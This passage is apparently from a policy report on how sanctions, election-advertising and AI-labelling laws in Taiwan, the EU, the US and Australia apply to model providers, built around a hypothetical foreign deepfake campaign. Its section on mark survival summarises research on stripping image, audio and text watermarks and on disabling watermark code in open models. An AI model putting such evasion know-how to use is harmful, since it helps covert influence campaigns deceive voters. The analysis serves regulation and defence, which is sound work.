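### Australia and Taiwan

Australia forbids making an asset available, directly or indirectly, to a person designated under its sanctions laws. Companies are strictly liable unless they prove that they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. As in the EU, a provider could dispute whether model access is an asset, though the definition includes intangible property.

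Taiwan has no comparable list of influence operators whom companies must refuse to serve. Liability under its Anti-Infiltration Act depends on who gave the instructions. The law on relations with China also bars Taiwanese people and companies from cooperating with Chinese party, military or government bodies without permission. Selling such a body an ordinary subscription probably does not count as cooperation, but building a custom model for a party propaganda office might.

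### Screening through a reseller

Companies usually screen customers by comparing names, addresses and payment details with the sanctions lists. In the running example, the provider would screen the reseller, find nothing and approve the sale. Even a provider that saw the contractor's name would find nothing if the contractor was unlisted and hid the source of its money. Some entries on the lists also lacked enough information for effective screening and were among the 84 that the U.S. Treasury removed in July 2026 (*Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*).

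A provider can require resellers to screen their customers and name them on request, and can itself check any data that passes through its systems, such as IP addresses or account details. In 2021 BitPay, an American payments company, paid $507,375 to settle OFAC's allegations that it had screened its merchants but not the merchants' customers, although it often had information showing that those customers were in embargoed places. A provider whose reseller passes on users' locations is in a similar position. If the reseller passes on nothing, the provider has less to check, though strict liability still applies. A foreign reseller that hides a blocked customer also risks liability, because US law forbids foreigners to cause an American company to breach sanctions.

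President Trump ordered rules in January 2021 to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud infrastructure providers verify who their foreign customers are and make their foreign resellers do the same, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose, so it would have applied to an operator that rented servers to run an open-weight model. It would not have covered a server in a rented apartment or ordinary access to a chatbot or model API, which is what the contractor bought.

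## Rules on foreign buyers of election advertising

Sanctions apply to people a government has named, while election advertising laws exclude foreigners as a class. These laws can therefore apply to an influence campaign before anyone has identified the state behind it. In Taiwan and the EU, businesses that sell political advertising must also find out who is buying it. American and Australian federal laws put most of the burden on the buyers and on the election campaigns that receive their money.

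A model provider has to check buyers only if it does some of an advertising business's work. The running example fits these laws poorly because the contractor bought no advertising space and instead posted from its own accounts.

### Taiwan's checks on buyers

Article 51 of Taiwan's Public Officials Election and Recall Act requires every campaign advertisement in the media or online to name who placed it and who paid for it. The same rule covers advertising for or against a recall, which is a vote to remove an elected official early. Article 51-1 requires media companies and "those who use the internet to provide services" to check who is buying the advertising. They may not accept campaign advertising, directly or indirectly, from foreigners, from people or organisations in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or from groups made up mainly of any of these. Unlike the Anti-Infiltration Act, these rules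 bar Japanese companies as well as Chinese ones.

Anyone who places an advertisement for a client must also check the client and give the media company the client's signed declaration. Under Article 51-2, the media company must keep that declaration for four years, along with the advertisement and its audience settings, so investigators can see whom the buyer was trying to reach.

Under the Act as Taiwan's Presidential Office promulgated it in July 2026, omitting the sponsor's details carries a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$2 million (about US$6,400 to US$64,000). Failing to check the buyer or keep the records carries a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$6,400 to US$318,000). In either case, the fine can instead be twice the advertising fee. The ban covers people who fund the advertisements as well as those who place them, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan bans China residents from publishing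 recall ads* (2023).

A signed declaration is weak protection against a professional, because the contractor could set up a Taiwanese company and lie. Checks work better against careless buyers, such as the network that Meta removed in March 2026, which paid for some of its advertising in yuan.

A chatbot company uses the internet to provide services, so it fits the literal wording of Article 51-1. But the duty to check applies only when a company publishes an advertisement or places one for somebody else, so it does not cover writing the text for a customer.

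### What the EU counts as a political advertising service

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, covers more stages of political advertising, from preparing a message to placing, promoting, publishing or delivering it. The message must come from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or be "liable and designed" to influence a vote or legislation. The work must also normally be paid for, done in-house or part of an advertising campaign. Personal opinions are exempt unless somebody pays for them.

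A provider of political advertising services is a business that does any of this work for others, and a sponsor is whoever requests the work or has it done on their behalf. Under these definitions the contractor is a provider and the foreign state is its sponsor, even though no platform sold them any space. The exclusion for content that users upload does not apply if a third party pays the user for the advertisement. But the platform earns nothing for carrying these posts, so the duties do not apply to it. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that the Commission's guidelines treat content that users upload directly in the same way.

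Like the draft lobbying directive, the regulation exempts "purely ancillary" services that do not directly influence content. The regulation adds that these services must have no direct influence on an advertisement's presentation and no direct control over its preparation or distribution. Examples in the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, include printing, computer services and graphic design. A model provider could claim to offer "computer services", but a model that writes the slogan plainly influences the content. Graphic design is an odd example because it also influences content, and its inclusion gives providers some room to argue that the exemption should be read broadly.

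### The three-month bar

In the last three months before any election or referendum in the EU, from local to European level, businesses may provide related political advertising services only to sponsors who declare that they are one of the following:

- an EU citizen
- a citizen of another country who lives permanently in the EU and may vote in that election
- an organisation established in the EU that nobody outside it ultimately owns or controls, apart from residents with a vote

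Member states may set a longer period. The contractor posts three weeks before the vote, so its work for the foreign state would be illegal.

The bar on advertisements from sponsors outside the EU in this period depends on what sponsors declare about themselves, so the European Commission (2025) is too optimistic in saying that such advertisements "will not be possible". Sponsors must tell the truth, but a provider need not investigate. It must demand a correction only if a declaration is "manifestly erroneous", meaning that the error is apparent from the advertisement, the sponsor's identity or the context. If a sponsor claimed to be a Belgian charity but paid from a foreign ministry's account, the provider would have to demand a correction, but a well-disguised front company might go unnoticed.

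The rule on ultimate control is meant to catch front companies. A consultation draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) defines control as decisive influence, which can come from shares, contracts or the power to shape a governing body. It also warns that deliberate efforts to evade the rules may count as circumvention.

Providers of political advertising services must also keep records for seven years, including who the sponsor was, what it paid and whether the money came from outside the EU. In the last month before a vote, larger firms have 48 hours to give the information they hold to the authorities. Publishers, the businesses that show the advertisement to the public, must label it with the sponsor's name. They must withdraw the advertisement if they cannot fill in missing information.

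Fines can reach 6 per cent of annual income or worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce the rules, usually in the country where the provider has its main establishment. For many AI companies that would be Ireland. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, Ireland initially suspended the rules until 31 October 2025, which exempted its own presidential election.

### Meta and Google leave the market

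Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop serving political advertising in the EU before the regulation took full effect. Meta announced a ban in July 2025 that also covered advertising on social issues, and it took effect in October. Both companies complained of legal uncertainty and requirements that were hard to meet.

Their withdrawal prevents foreign states from openly buying political advertising from either company at any time of year, but it also shuts out domestic campaigners. A critic quoted by Pulse Z argued that the bans favour those who already dominate public debate and reduce civic groups' visibility and donations. The article also warns that persuasion is moving into private messaging groups and influencer deals, which are harder to audit.

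This shift makes language models more useful to campaigners, because a campaign that cannot pay to reach people needs more posts. Russia's Internet Research Agency relied mainly on unpaid posts even when it could advertise freely. It spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements between 2015 and 2017, and Facebook estimated that its unpaid posts might have reached 126 million people. Checks on advertising buyers would not have applied to those posts.

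### The American ban on foreign spending

Section 30121 of title 52 of the US Code bars foreign nationals from contributing or spending money, directly or indirectly, in connection with a federal, state or local election. It also bars anyone from soliciting or accepting their contributions. Foreign nationals include foreign governments, companies organised abroad, and individuals who are neither American nationals nor permanent residents. Unlike the election sanctions order, the ban applies to mayoral elections.

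A regulation of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, prohibits anyone from knowingly providing "substantial assistance" with a forbidden contribution or expenditure. A person acts "knowingly" if they are aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask whether the money is foreign, and they fail to make a reasonable inquiry. Such facts can include a foreign address or a transfer from a foreign bank.

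In the running example, the faked confession would not by itself make a reasonable person ask about foreign money. Thousands of comments praising one foreign government might, and the provider would then obviously need to ask the reseller who the customer is. This reasonable-person test sets a much lower threshold than the criminal law on aiding. But in 2002 the FEC explained "substantial assistance" as active involvement intended to help the transaction succeed. A provider selling access on standard terms has no such intention, so it would probably not be liable even if it failed to ask.

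The leading case on the ban is *Bluman v. FEC* (2011). Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to donate to candidates and to hand out flyers supporting President Obama's re-election. Asenath Steiman, a doctor with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, also wanted to contribute. A panel of three federal judges ruled against them, holding that the government may exclude foreign citizens from activities that are part of democratic self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without writing an opinion.

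The *Bluman* judges also read the ban narrowly, as covering donations to candidates and parties and spending that expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat, but not issue advocacy. On that reading, if a foreign ministry paid for comments, the ban would cover one urging people to vote against the candidate but not one complaining about tariffs. The faked confession is harder to classify because it does not mention voting. Under an FEC regulation, a message can count as express advocacy if a reasonable person could only understand it as urging a candidate's election or defeat. A prosecutor would stress the timing, and the defence would argue that accusing someone of a crime is not the same as asking people to vote against them.

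A foreign-owned provider can also break the ban by giving a campaign services free or below the usual price, which the FEC treats as contributions. If a French AI company gave a Senate campaign a free business licence that others pay for, it would probably be making an illegal foreign contribution. Letting campaign staff use a chatbot that is free to everyone should not raise the same problem.

### Who checks buyers in the United States

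Federal law requires advertisers to disclose in many paid political messages who paid for them. Since 2023, FEC rules have expressly covered advertisements placed for a fee on another person's website or app. No federal statute requires online platforms to verify that a buyer is American.

Some American states have tried to make online publishers disclose information about political advertising. After the Russian advertisements of 2016, Maryland required them to publish details of the buyers and keep records for state inspection. Newspapers sued, and in 2019 a federal appeals court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment as applied to them. Washington State requires companies that sell political advertising to disclose information about it on request, and in 2022 a judge fined Meta $24.7 million for failing to comply. Given the Maryland ruling, an American law modelled on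 Taiwan's Article 51-1 could face a serious constitutional challenge.

### The FEC's AI rule and its missing quorum

In September 2024 the FEC declined a petition from Public Citizen, a consumer group, for a new rule on deceptive AI in campaigns. It instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law. The FEC said the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology somebody uses.

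Under that ban, candidates and their agents may not pose as another candidate's campaign in a way that damages it, and nobody may raise money by pretending to act for a candidate or party. The contractor works for a foreign state and asks for no donations, so neither prohibition seems to apply to the faked confession. The interpretive rule gives model providers no new duty and does not require anyone to check where money comes from.

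Since 1 May 2025 the FEC has been unable to enforce even the older rules properly. The six-seat commission needs four agreeing votes to make rules or take enforcement action, and it has had fewer than four members. The Congressional Research Service counts this as the fourth such lapse in the agency's history. In April 2026 the FEC (2026) told a court that it could not authorise its own defence in a lawsuit.

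As of 7 December 2026, the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) had only two commissioners left and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters. About a third of those were nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, whose confirmation would restore the quorum. A Senate committee had advanced them along party lines on 1 December, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

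Confirming the nominees would not guarantee action, because the commission often splits along party lines and has lost experienced staff. Companies still face legal risk during the lapse, because the Justice Department can prosecute wilful violations without the FEC, and a new quorum could take up cases that are still within the time limit.

### Australia's rules on authorisation and donations

Australia's Commonwealth Electoral Act regulates the source of a message and the source of campaign money separately. If anyone paid for any part of an electoral advertisement's production or distribution, the advertisement must name the person who authorised it and their town or city. Using a paid AI model to make the clip could therefore trigger this requirement, even if posting it was free. But the duty falls on whoever approved the content, which in the running example is the contractor or the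 state, not the provider.

Australian amendments in 2018 barred foreign donors from giving A$100 or more to parties and candidates, among others. In 2022 Parliament barred foreign campaigners from authorising certain electoral material or incurring electoral expenditure of A$1,000 or more in a financial year. Generating 10,000 short comments might cost less than A$1,000, but the contractor's wages would probably take the total over the limit.

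Australia defines a foreign donor more narrowly than the EU defines a foreign sponsor. A private company incorporated in Australia generally does not count as foreign, even if its owner does. The Australian subsidiary of an overseas AI company could therefore donate, whereas an equivalent EU subsidiary could not sponsor advertising in the three months before a vote. Free services can count as gifts, so an overseas parent company should not offer a party a special discount.

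### Three AI products

The duties on a provider grow as its product moves from writing an advertisement to choosing its audience and then to displaying it.

| Product | Taiwan | European Union | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model drafts an advertisement | No duty to check | Probably none for a general chatbot, but likely for a tool sold to campaigns | No duty to check; liable for knowing substantial assistance | The person who approves the content must authorise it |
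| A tool also targets and places it | Check the client and obtain a signed declaration | Check declarations, keep records and follow data rules | More exposed if it handles the client's money | Same as for drafting |
| A chatbot carries it | Check the buyer, show the sponsor and keep records | Add labels and a transparency notice, on top of the checks | The advertiser discloses who paid | Same as for drafting |

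In the EU, a general chatbot that writes a leaflet for a party worker resembles a word processor more than an advertising agency. The party is doing the work in-house, and most in-house work falls outside the duties on service providers. A subscription to a general chatbot is also hard to describe as "a service consisting of political advertising". By contrast, a company that trains a product to write attack advertisements and markets it to campaigns should expect to ask for declarations and keep records, because the product prepares political messages for payment and directly influences their content. No court appears to have decided how to distinguish the two.

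If the tool also selects recipients and buys the space, its provider would probably count in Taiwan as placing the advertisement for a client, even if an AI agent did the buying. In the United States, a tool that takes a foreign client's budget and pays a platform with it acts much like a conduit, and the FEC named conduits when it explained "substantial assistance".

The EU restricts online political targeting that uses personal data. Whoever decides how to use the data must have collected it directly from the person it describes and obtained that person's explicit consent specifically for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, is illegal even with consent. The advertisement must come with information about any AI system that helped to target or deliver it. These provisions do not require a notice that AI wrote the text. The laws on marking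 AI content and on AI-made campaign media address such notices. The targeting provisions also do not cover a model that writes 50 versions of a message for 50 imagined types of voter, unless somebody uses personal data to choose who receives each version.

A provider whose chatbot shows paid political messages is a publisher under the EU regulation and must give users a way to report unlawful advertisements. In the last month before a vote, larger publishers must normally process each report within 48 hours. The recitals mention sponsored search results and paid promotion inside other content, so the rules cover more than banners. If a party paid for the chatbot to recommend its candidate, the answer would need a label. An answer criticising the same candidate would not need one if nobody paid for that message, even if the user paid for a subscription.

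A provider whose chatbot chose political advertisements by reading a user's conversations would also need that user's separate, explicit consent. In Taiwan, the provider would have to stop campaign advertising on voting day. CNA reported that the election commission applied this ban to the internet in a recall vote. The Act allows fines for both the buyer of an advertisement and the company that accepts the order.

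A provider can avoid most of these obligations by refusing political advertisements. In January 2026, OpenAI said that the advertisements it planned to test in ChatGPT would not appear near sensitive topics such as politics. That policy controls where advertisements appear, so a provider would still have to check whether the advertisements themselves were political. A foreign buyer could describe an advertisement attacking a candidate as a documentary trailer and try to place it beside a conversation about films.

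## Marking and labelling AI-generated content

Unlike the advertising rules, marking rules apply to a model provider because its product generates content, whoever the customer is. In the EU, the provider in the running example must mark the faked confession as AI-made, even though the order came through a reseller and the provider does not know who placed it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes providers responsible for marks that only software can read, and deployers (professional users) responsible for labels that people can see or hear. A propagandist will not add the label, so content from a covert campaign will usually carry only the provider's mark.

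### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article's seven paragraphs as the EU amended them in July 2026. The European Commission (2026) has written guidelines interpreting them. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in every language. Even then, they do not bind courts, and in July the CJEU overrode the Commission's guidance on banned Russian broadcasters.

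**Paragraph 1** requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission's examples include bots on social networks. The Commission also expects an AI agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting, which is similar to what FARA requires of a human agent. If the contractor let an AI agent run the fake accounts and argue with voters, the agent's provider should have built it to disclose that it is AI. If the contractor copies comments from a chatbot and posts them, paragraph 1 does not protect the readers, because they do not interact with the system directly.

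Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can read the mark and detect that AI made or altered the content. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not apply to standard editing, to changes that leave the user's material substantially the same, or to certain police uses. The European Commission's answers to common questions, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, also exclude source code and very short strings of characters.

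Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the statute and the guidelines, gives correcting grammar, reducing noise and minor cropping as examples of edits that are exempt from marking, while translating, summarising, replacing a face and rewriting that changes a text's style or meaning are not exempt. A Chinese content farm left in a post its request to rewrite an article for Taiwanese readers. On that reading, the rewritten text would have needed a mark if the EU rules had applied.

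**Paragraph 3** requires people who use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to inform those exposed to them. It has little to do with influence campaigns.

Paragraph 4 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The Act's definition covers images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission counts someone who could plausibly exist as "existing". A realistic photograph of an invented citizen, like those that AI personas posted before Taiwan's 2026 elections, could therefore be a deepfake in the EU.

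The maker of a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. According to Orrick, this special rule does not cover ambiguous content, and the test for deception takes account of children, older people and those with little digital experience. The faked confession would not become satire merely because the account's profile contained the word "parody".

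Paragraph 4 also covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Among the contractor's 10,000 comments, one alleging that the candidate had closed a hospital would probably qualify, while one that only expressed disgust might not count as informing the public. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, so a newspaper can print edited AI drafts without a label. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, not just the spelling. The contractor might read every comment, but would struggle to show that anyone held editorial responsibility for posts under invented names.

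The labelling duty applies to a contractor outside the EU who expects the material to reach people there, for example by posting a deepfake on the open internet. Private individuals are not deployers, but the provider must still mark the content those individuals generate. A foreign ministry that only commissioned the campaign and made no decisions about the use of AI would not be a deployer either.

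Paragraph 5 requires a clear notice no later than a person's first exposure, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark or on a notice in the closing credits. Paragraph 6 leaves other transparency laws in place, including the rules on labelling political advertising. Paragraph 7 lets the Commission impose common technical rules if an industry code proves inadequate.

### Dates, fines and enforcers

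All of these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, except that the Digital Omnibus gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking. A provider whose video model was released in 2025 could therefore have delivered the confession without a mark in November 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the extra time did not cover the contractor's duty to label the clip.

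Some web pages still give 2 February 2027 as the deadline for older systems. The Commission originally proposed that date and the Council supported it, while the European Parliament wanted 2 November 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the four-month period was a late compromise between these positions. The February date still applies to a separate commitment in the code of practice to make different companies' detectors work together.

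Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller companies. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office has sole authority where the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office would therefore probably supervise the provider in the running example.

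### How marks work

Signed metadata is information attached to a file, with a digital signature that shows who attached it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. When a model finishes a video, the provider's software calculates a short digital summary of the file, called a hash, adds it to a record of which tool made the video and when, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the hash. If somebody has since altered the video or the record, the check fails. A valid signature is very strong evidence of origin, but the record is easy to delete, so a file without a record could come from anywhere.

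A watermark is part of the content. For images and video, developers typically train two neural networks together. One makes tiny changes to the pixels, and the other learns to detect them even in compressed, cropped or recoloured copies. The first network spreads the changes widely, so a fragment of a copy can be enough to detect them.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark changes the choice of words. In the best-known simple design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves before each new token, which is a word or part of one. The model then slightly favours green. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. Human writing should contain about half, so if a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the number of standard deviations above chance is:

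z = (g − T/2) ÷ (√T ÷ 2)

If 70 per cent of the tokens in a 200-token text are green, z is about 5.7, and a human text has less than a one in 100 million chance of scoring that high. At the same percentage, a 30-token comment has a z of only 2.2, and about 2 per cent of human comments would score at least that high. A platform that flagged comments at that score would wrongly flag more than 20,000 of every million human comments of that length.

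An investigator who already suspected 100 particular comments could test their 3,000 tokens together. If the comments still carried the watermark, it would stand out clearly, at nearly 22 standard deviations. A text watermark might therefore help confirm that a cluster of accounts used one company's model, but the investigator would have to find the cluster another way.

The remaining technique is logging, in which the provider keeps a copy or a fingerprint of each output and compares suspicious material with these records. A fingerprint for images or video is a short code that stays similar when the picture changes slightly, unlike a hash, which changes completely. The contractor cannot remove the log because it is on the provider's computers. However, only the provider can search it, and storing what customers generate reduces their privacy.

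### What the code of practice asks for

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns Article 50's general wording into technical commitments. The code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in July 2026. A company that has not signed must show that it complies in another way and can expect more questions from regulators.

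Providers that sign must mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with at least digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, notes that only C2PA currently meets the description of signed metadata. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata and needs only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens, about 150 English words, needs no mark.

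Most social media comments are shorter than that. The contractor could ask for 50 comments in one reply, which would make the reply long enough to need a watermark. But each comment would be posted separately, and a detector could determine little from a single comment. The code therefore does almost nothing about the 10,000 comments.

Signatories must also:

- offer a free tool that checks for their marks, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use
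- preserve metadata on material that users feed into their systems, where technically feasible
- forbid customers to remove metadata deliberately
- refrain from selling or advertising tools for evading marks
- test their marks against ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping and filming a screen, and against deliberate attacks

The code sets no numerical pass mark for these tests. Companies can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They may also restrict the plain-text detector to experts such as journalists, researchers and police, because it produces more errors.

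Logs are optional, and a company cannot rely on them alone. A signatory that keeps a log for this purpose must let users control what the log records and how long the data is stored. That protects journalists and dissidents, but it could also let the contractor switch the log off. This rule does not cover the provider's separate records for detecting abuse, and the code creates no general duty to log prompts.

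The code provides an icon with the letters "AI" as a label, and signatories should place it where viewers will notice it without clicking. A video needs the icon at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken notice.

The European Commission (2026) reported that the code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. These 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance. Companies that have not signed may still mark their output. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names ElevenLabs and OpenAI among the companies that Google is working with as it promotes its own watermark, SynthID.

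### How well marks survive

Metadata often disappears without anyone attacking it. In October 2025 the Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real footage, and it put the notice in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had labelled only about 30 per cent of the 516 AI-generated posts in its audit. Both tests measured what platforms showed users, so a missing label could mean that the platform had stripped the mark, failed to read it or chosen not to display it.

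Watermarks survive everyday handling much better, because developers train them on compressed and cropped copies. They are less reliable against deliberate removal. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, attacked seven image watermarks without knowing how each worked or using its detector. After the attack, the most resistant of the seven was detectable in only 43 per cent of images. In a contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in late 2024, the winning team removed 95.7 per cent of watermarks with negligible damage to the images.

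Audio watermarks are no safer. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine against 22 kinds of removal attack, including ordinary distortions, and none survived them all. For text, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a rewriting attack that defeated seven recent watermarks almost every time, for $0.88 per million tokens. At that price, the contractor could rewrite all 10,000 comments for less than a dollar.

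These results mostly concern research watermarks, and companies do not publish enough about their own watermarks for outsiders to test them as thoroughly. The attacks also take some skill, and the operator who left a prompt in a published post was evidently careless. Marking will therefore probably help detect hurried or careless campaigns more often than professional ones.

Attackers can also add marks to real content. Müller and colleagues (2025) showed that someone with an unrelated image model could forge certain watermarks on real pictures, and a campaign could use this to make genuine footage of a bribe look AI-generated. The code requires signatories to test for tampering that misrepresents where content came from. Signatures are much harder to forge than watermarks. In a 2026 report, Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and favoured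 signed metadata together with a watermark that can be used to recover the metadata if it is lost.

### The clip from generation to posting

If the election is in an EU country and the provider follows the code, the confession clip would pass through these stages:

| Stage | Duty under Article 50 | Signed metadata | Watermark | Provider's fingerprint log, if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The video model generates the clip | Provider marks it | Present | Present | Recorded |
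| The contractor trims it and adds captions | None yet, but the provider's terms forbid stripping metadata | Often lost on export | Probably survives | Probably still matches |
| The contractor posts it | Contractor labels it as AI-generated | Often lost on upload | Probably survives | Probably still matches |
| A voter films the screen and shares the result | None, if the sharing is personal | Lost | May survive | May match |
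| The contractor runs a removal tool before posting | Contractor still has to label it | Lost | Probably lost | May match |

A reseller that becomes a provider by offering an app under its own brand also has a duty to mark its output. It can rely on the original provider's watermark, but it remains responsible if the output lacks one. Article 50 imposes no duties on a company that is only a distributor.

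After the contractor posts the clip, the candidate's staff would have to guess which company's detector to try. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to query each provider separately. By 2 February 2027 signatories must implement a fix, such as a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use, or a shared service that checks the file against all of them. A positive result would come as a signed, dated record that the staff could send to the platform. The record would show which system made the clip but not which customer ordered it, which only the provider might be able to work out from its account records.

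A negative result would prove very little, because the clip could be genuine, it could come from a model that adds no mark, or the contractor could have removed the mark.

### Open-weight models

Article 50 applies to AI systems rather than models, so a developer that publishes a finished open-source application has a marking duty, but one that publishes only a model's weights does not. The Commission still encourages developers of such models to help others comply. A contractor who downloads a video model and builds a private tool around it might be both provider and deployer, and so have to mark and label its videos. Ignoring the marking duty would then be a further breach, but the clip would still be unmarked.

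The technical problem is harder than the legal one. Developers often add watermarks in the software that runs a model, and anyone with a copy can delete that step. In the original Stable Diffusion image model, disabling a single line of code was enough. Researchers have tried to build watermarks into a model's weights, but Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods for language models do not reliably survive further training and other common modifications.

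To follow the code on this point, open-source developers need only tell users in the documentation that removing metadata is bad practice. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, had asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models in its comments on the second draft, and warned that companies would disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. The final text encourages signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata, which matters to an activist whose edited video might otherwise reveal a name or location.

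A foreign provider that does not sell in the EU may also be exempt. The Commission considers that unforeseeable or unauthorised use of such a company's output in Europe should not by itself trigger the duties. This could cover a Chinese model that its developer offers only in China. Since September 2025, China has required AI services to put both visible labels and hidden metadata on synthetic content. Users can ask for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. An operation with official approval would face little risk of punishment under these rules.

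### California, Taiwan and Australia

California's AI Transparency Act (2024) is the closest American equivalent to Article 50(2). It covers companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also let users add a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The act does not cover text, so in California the provider would have to mark the confession but not the 10,000 comments.

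The Californian act deals with resellers more directly than Article 50 does. A company that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026, the same day Article 50 takes effect, and extended the act to other companies. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows recognised standards, show it to users and not knowingly remove it. Sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that omit the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users embed such data in genuine recordings. California therefore puts duties on the platform that carries the clip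 and the site from which the contractor might download a model, neither of which Article 50 covers.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which the legislature passed in December 2025, sets out the principle that AI output should carry appropriate disclosure or labels so that people can assess the risks. The act mainly guides government policy and sets no fines for providers that ignore the principle. Taiwan's 2024 anti-fraud law imposes a narrower duty on online advertising platforms, which must disclose when an advertisement uses a deepfake or an AI-generated image of a person. This duty would not cover videos that people post from their own accounts rather than run as advertisements.

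Australia does not require providers to mark AI-generated content and relies on voluntary guidance. In late 2025 its National AI Centre published *Being clear about AI-generated content*, which recommends that businesses use visible labels, watermarks and metadata, and do more as the potential harm increases. A provider that follows the EU code would already go further than this guidance.

### Whether labels change belief

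Marks and labels help voters only if voters treat content differently once they know it is AI-made. Clark and Lewandowsky tested almost exactly the running example in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three fairly small experiments, participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, some after being warned that the video was fake. The warnings helped, but many participants who believed them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

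Labels seem to have even less effect on how persuasive arguments are. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human expert had. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. More than 90 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to the messages' persuasive effect. This seriously limits what labelling the contractor's comments could achieve, though participants knew they were in a study, and a label might matter more on a post that claims to come from a neighbour.

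In a study of nearly 5,000 British and American participants, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling news headlines "AI-generated" made people rate them as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". A campaign that labels an accurate AI-made explainer may therefore lose some trust.

The think tank interface argued in comments on the Commission's guidelines that disclosure is a useful first step but not sufficient protection. The experiments support that view, at least for a fake confession. They also suggest that a platform would help the candidate more by stating that the confession never happened than by adding an "AI" icon, since the icon shows that the video was made with AI but not whether its content is true.

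Labels can also affect how people judge posts without them. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, readers became more likely to believe false headlines without a warning, which they called the implied truth effect. If AI labels have the same effect, the contractor's unlabelled confession could become more believable as honest users label their videos more consistently.

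## Bans and removal duties for deepfakes of candidates

A mark on the faked confession can at best show that a machine made it. Other laws determine whether anyone must take the clip down and who can go to prison for spreading it. Nearly all of these laws apply to the person who publishes a deepfake or the service that carries it, and a model provider is usually neither.

### Taiwan's removal procedure

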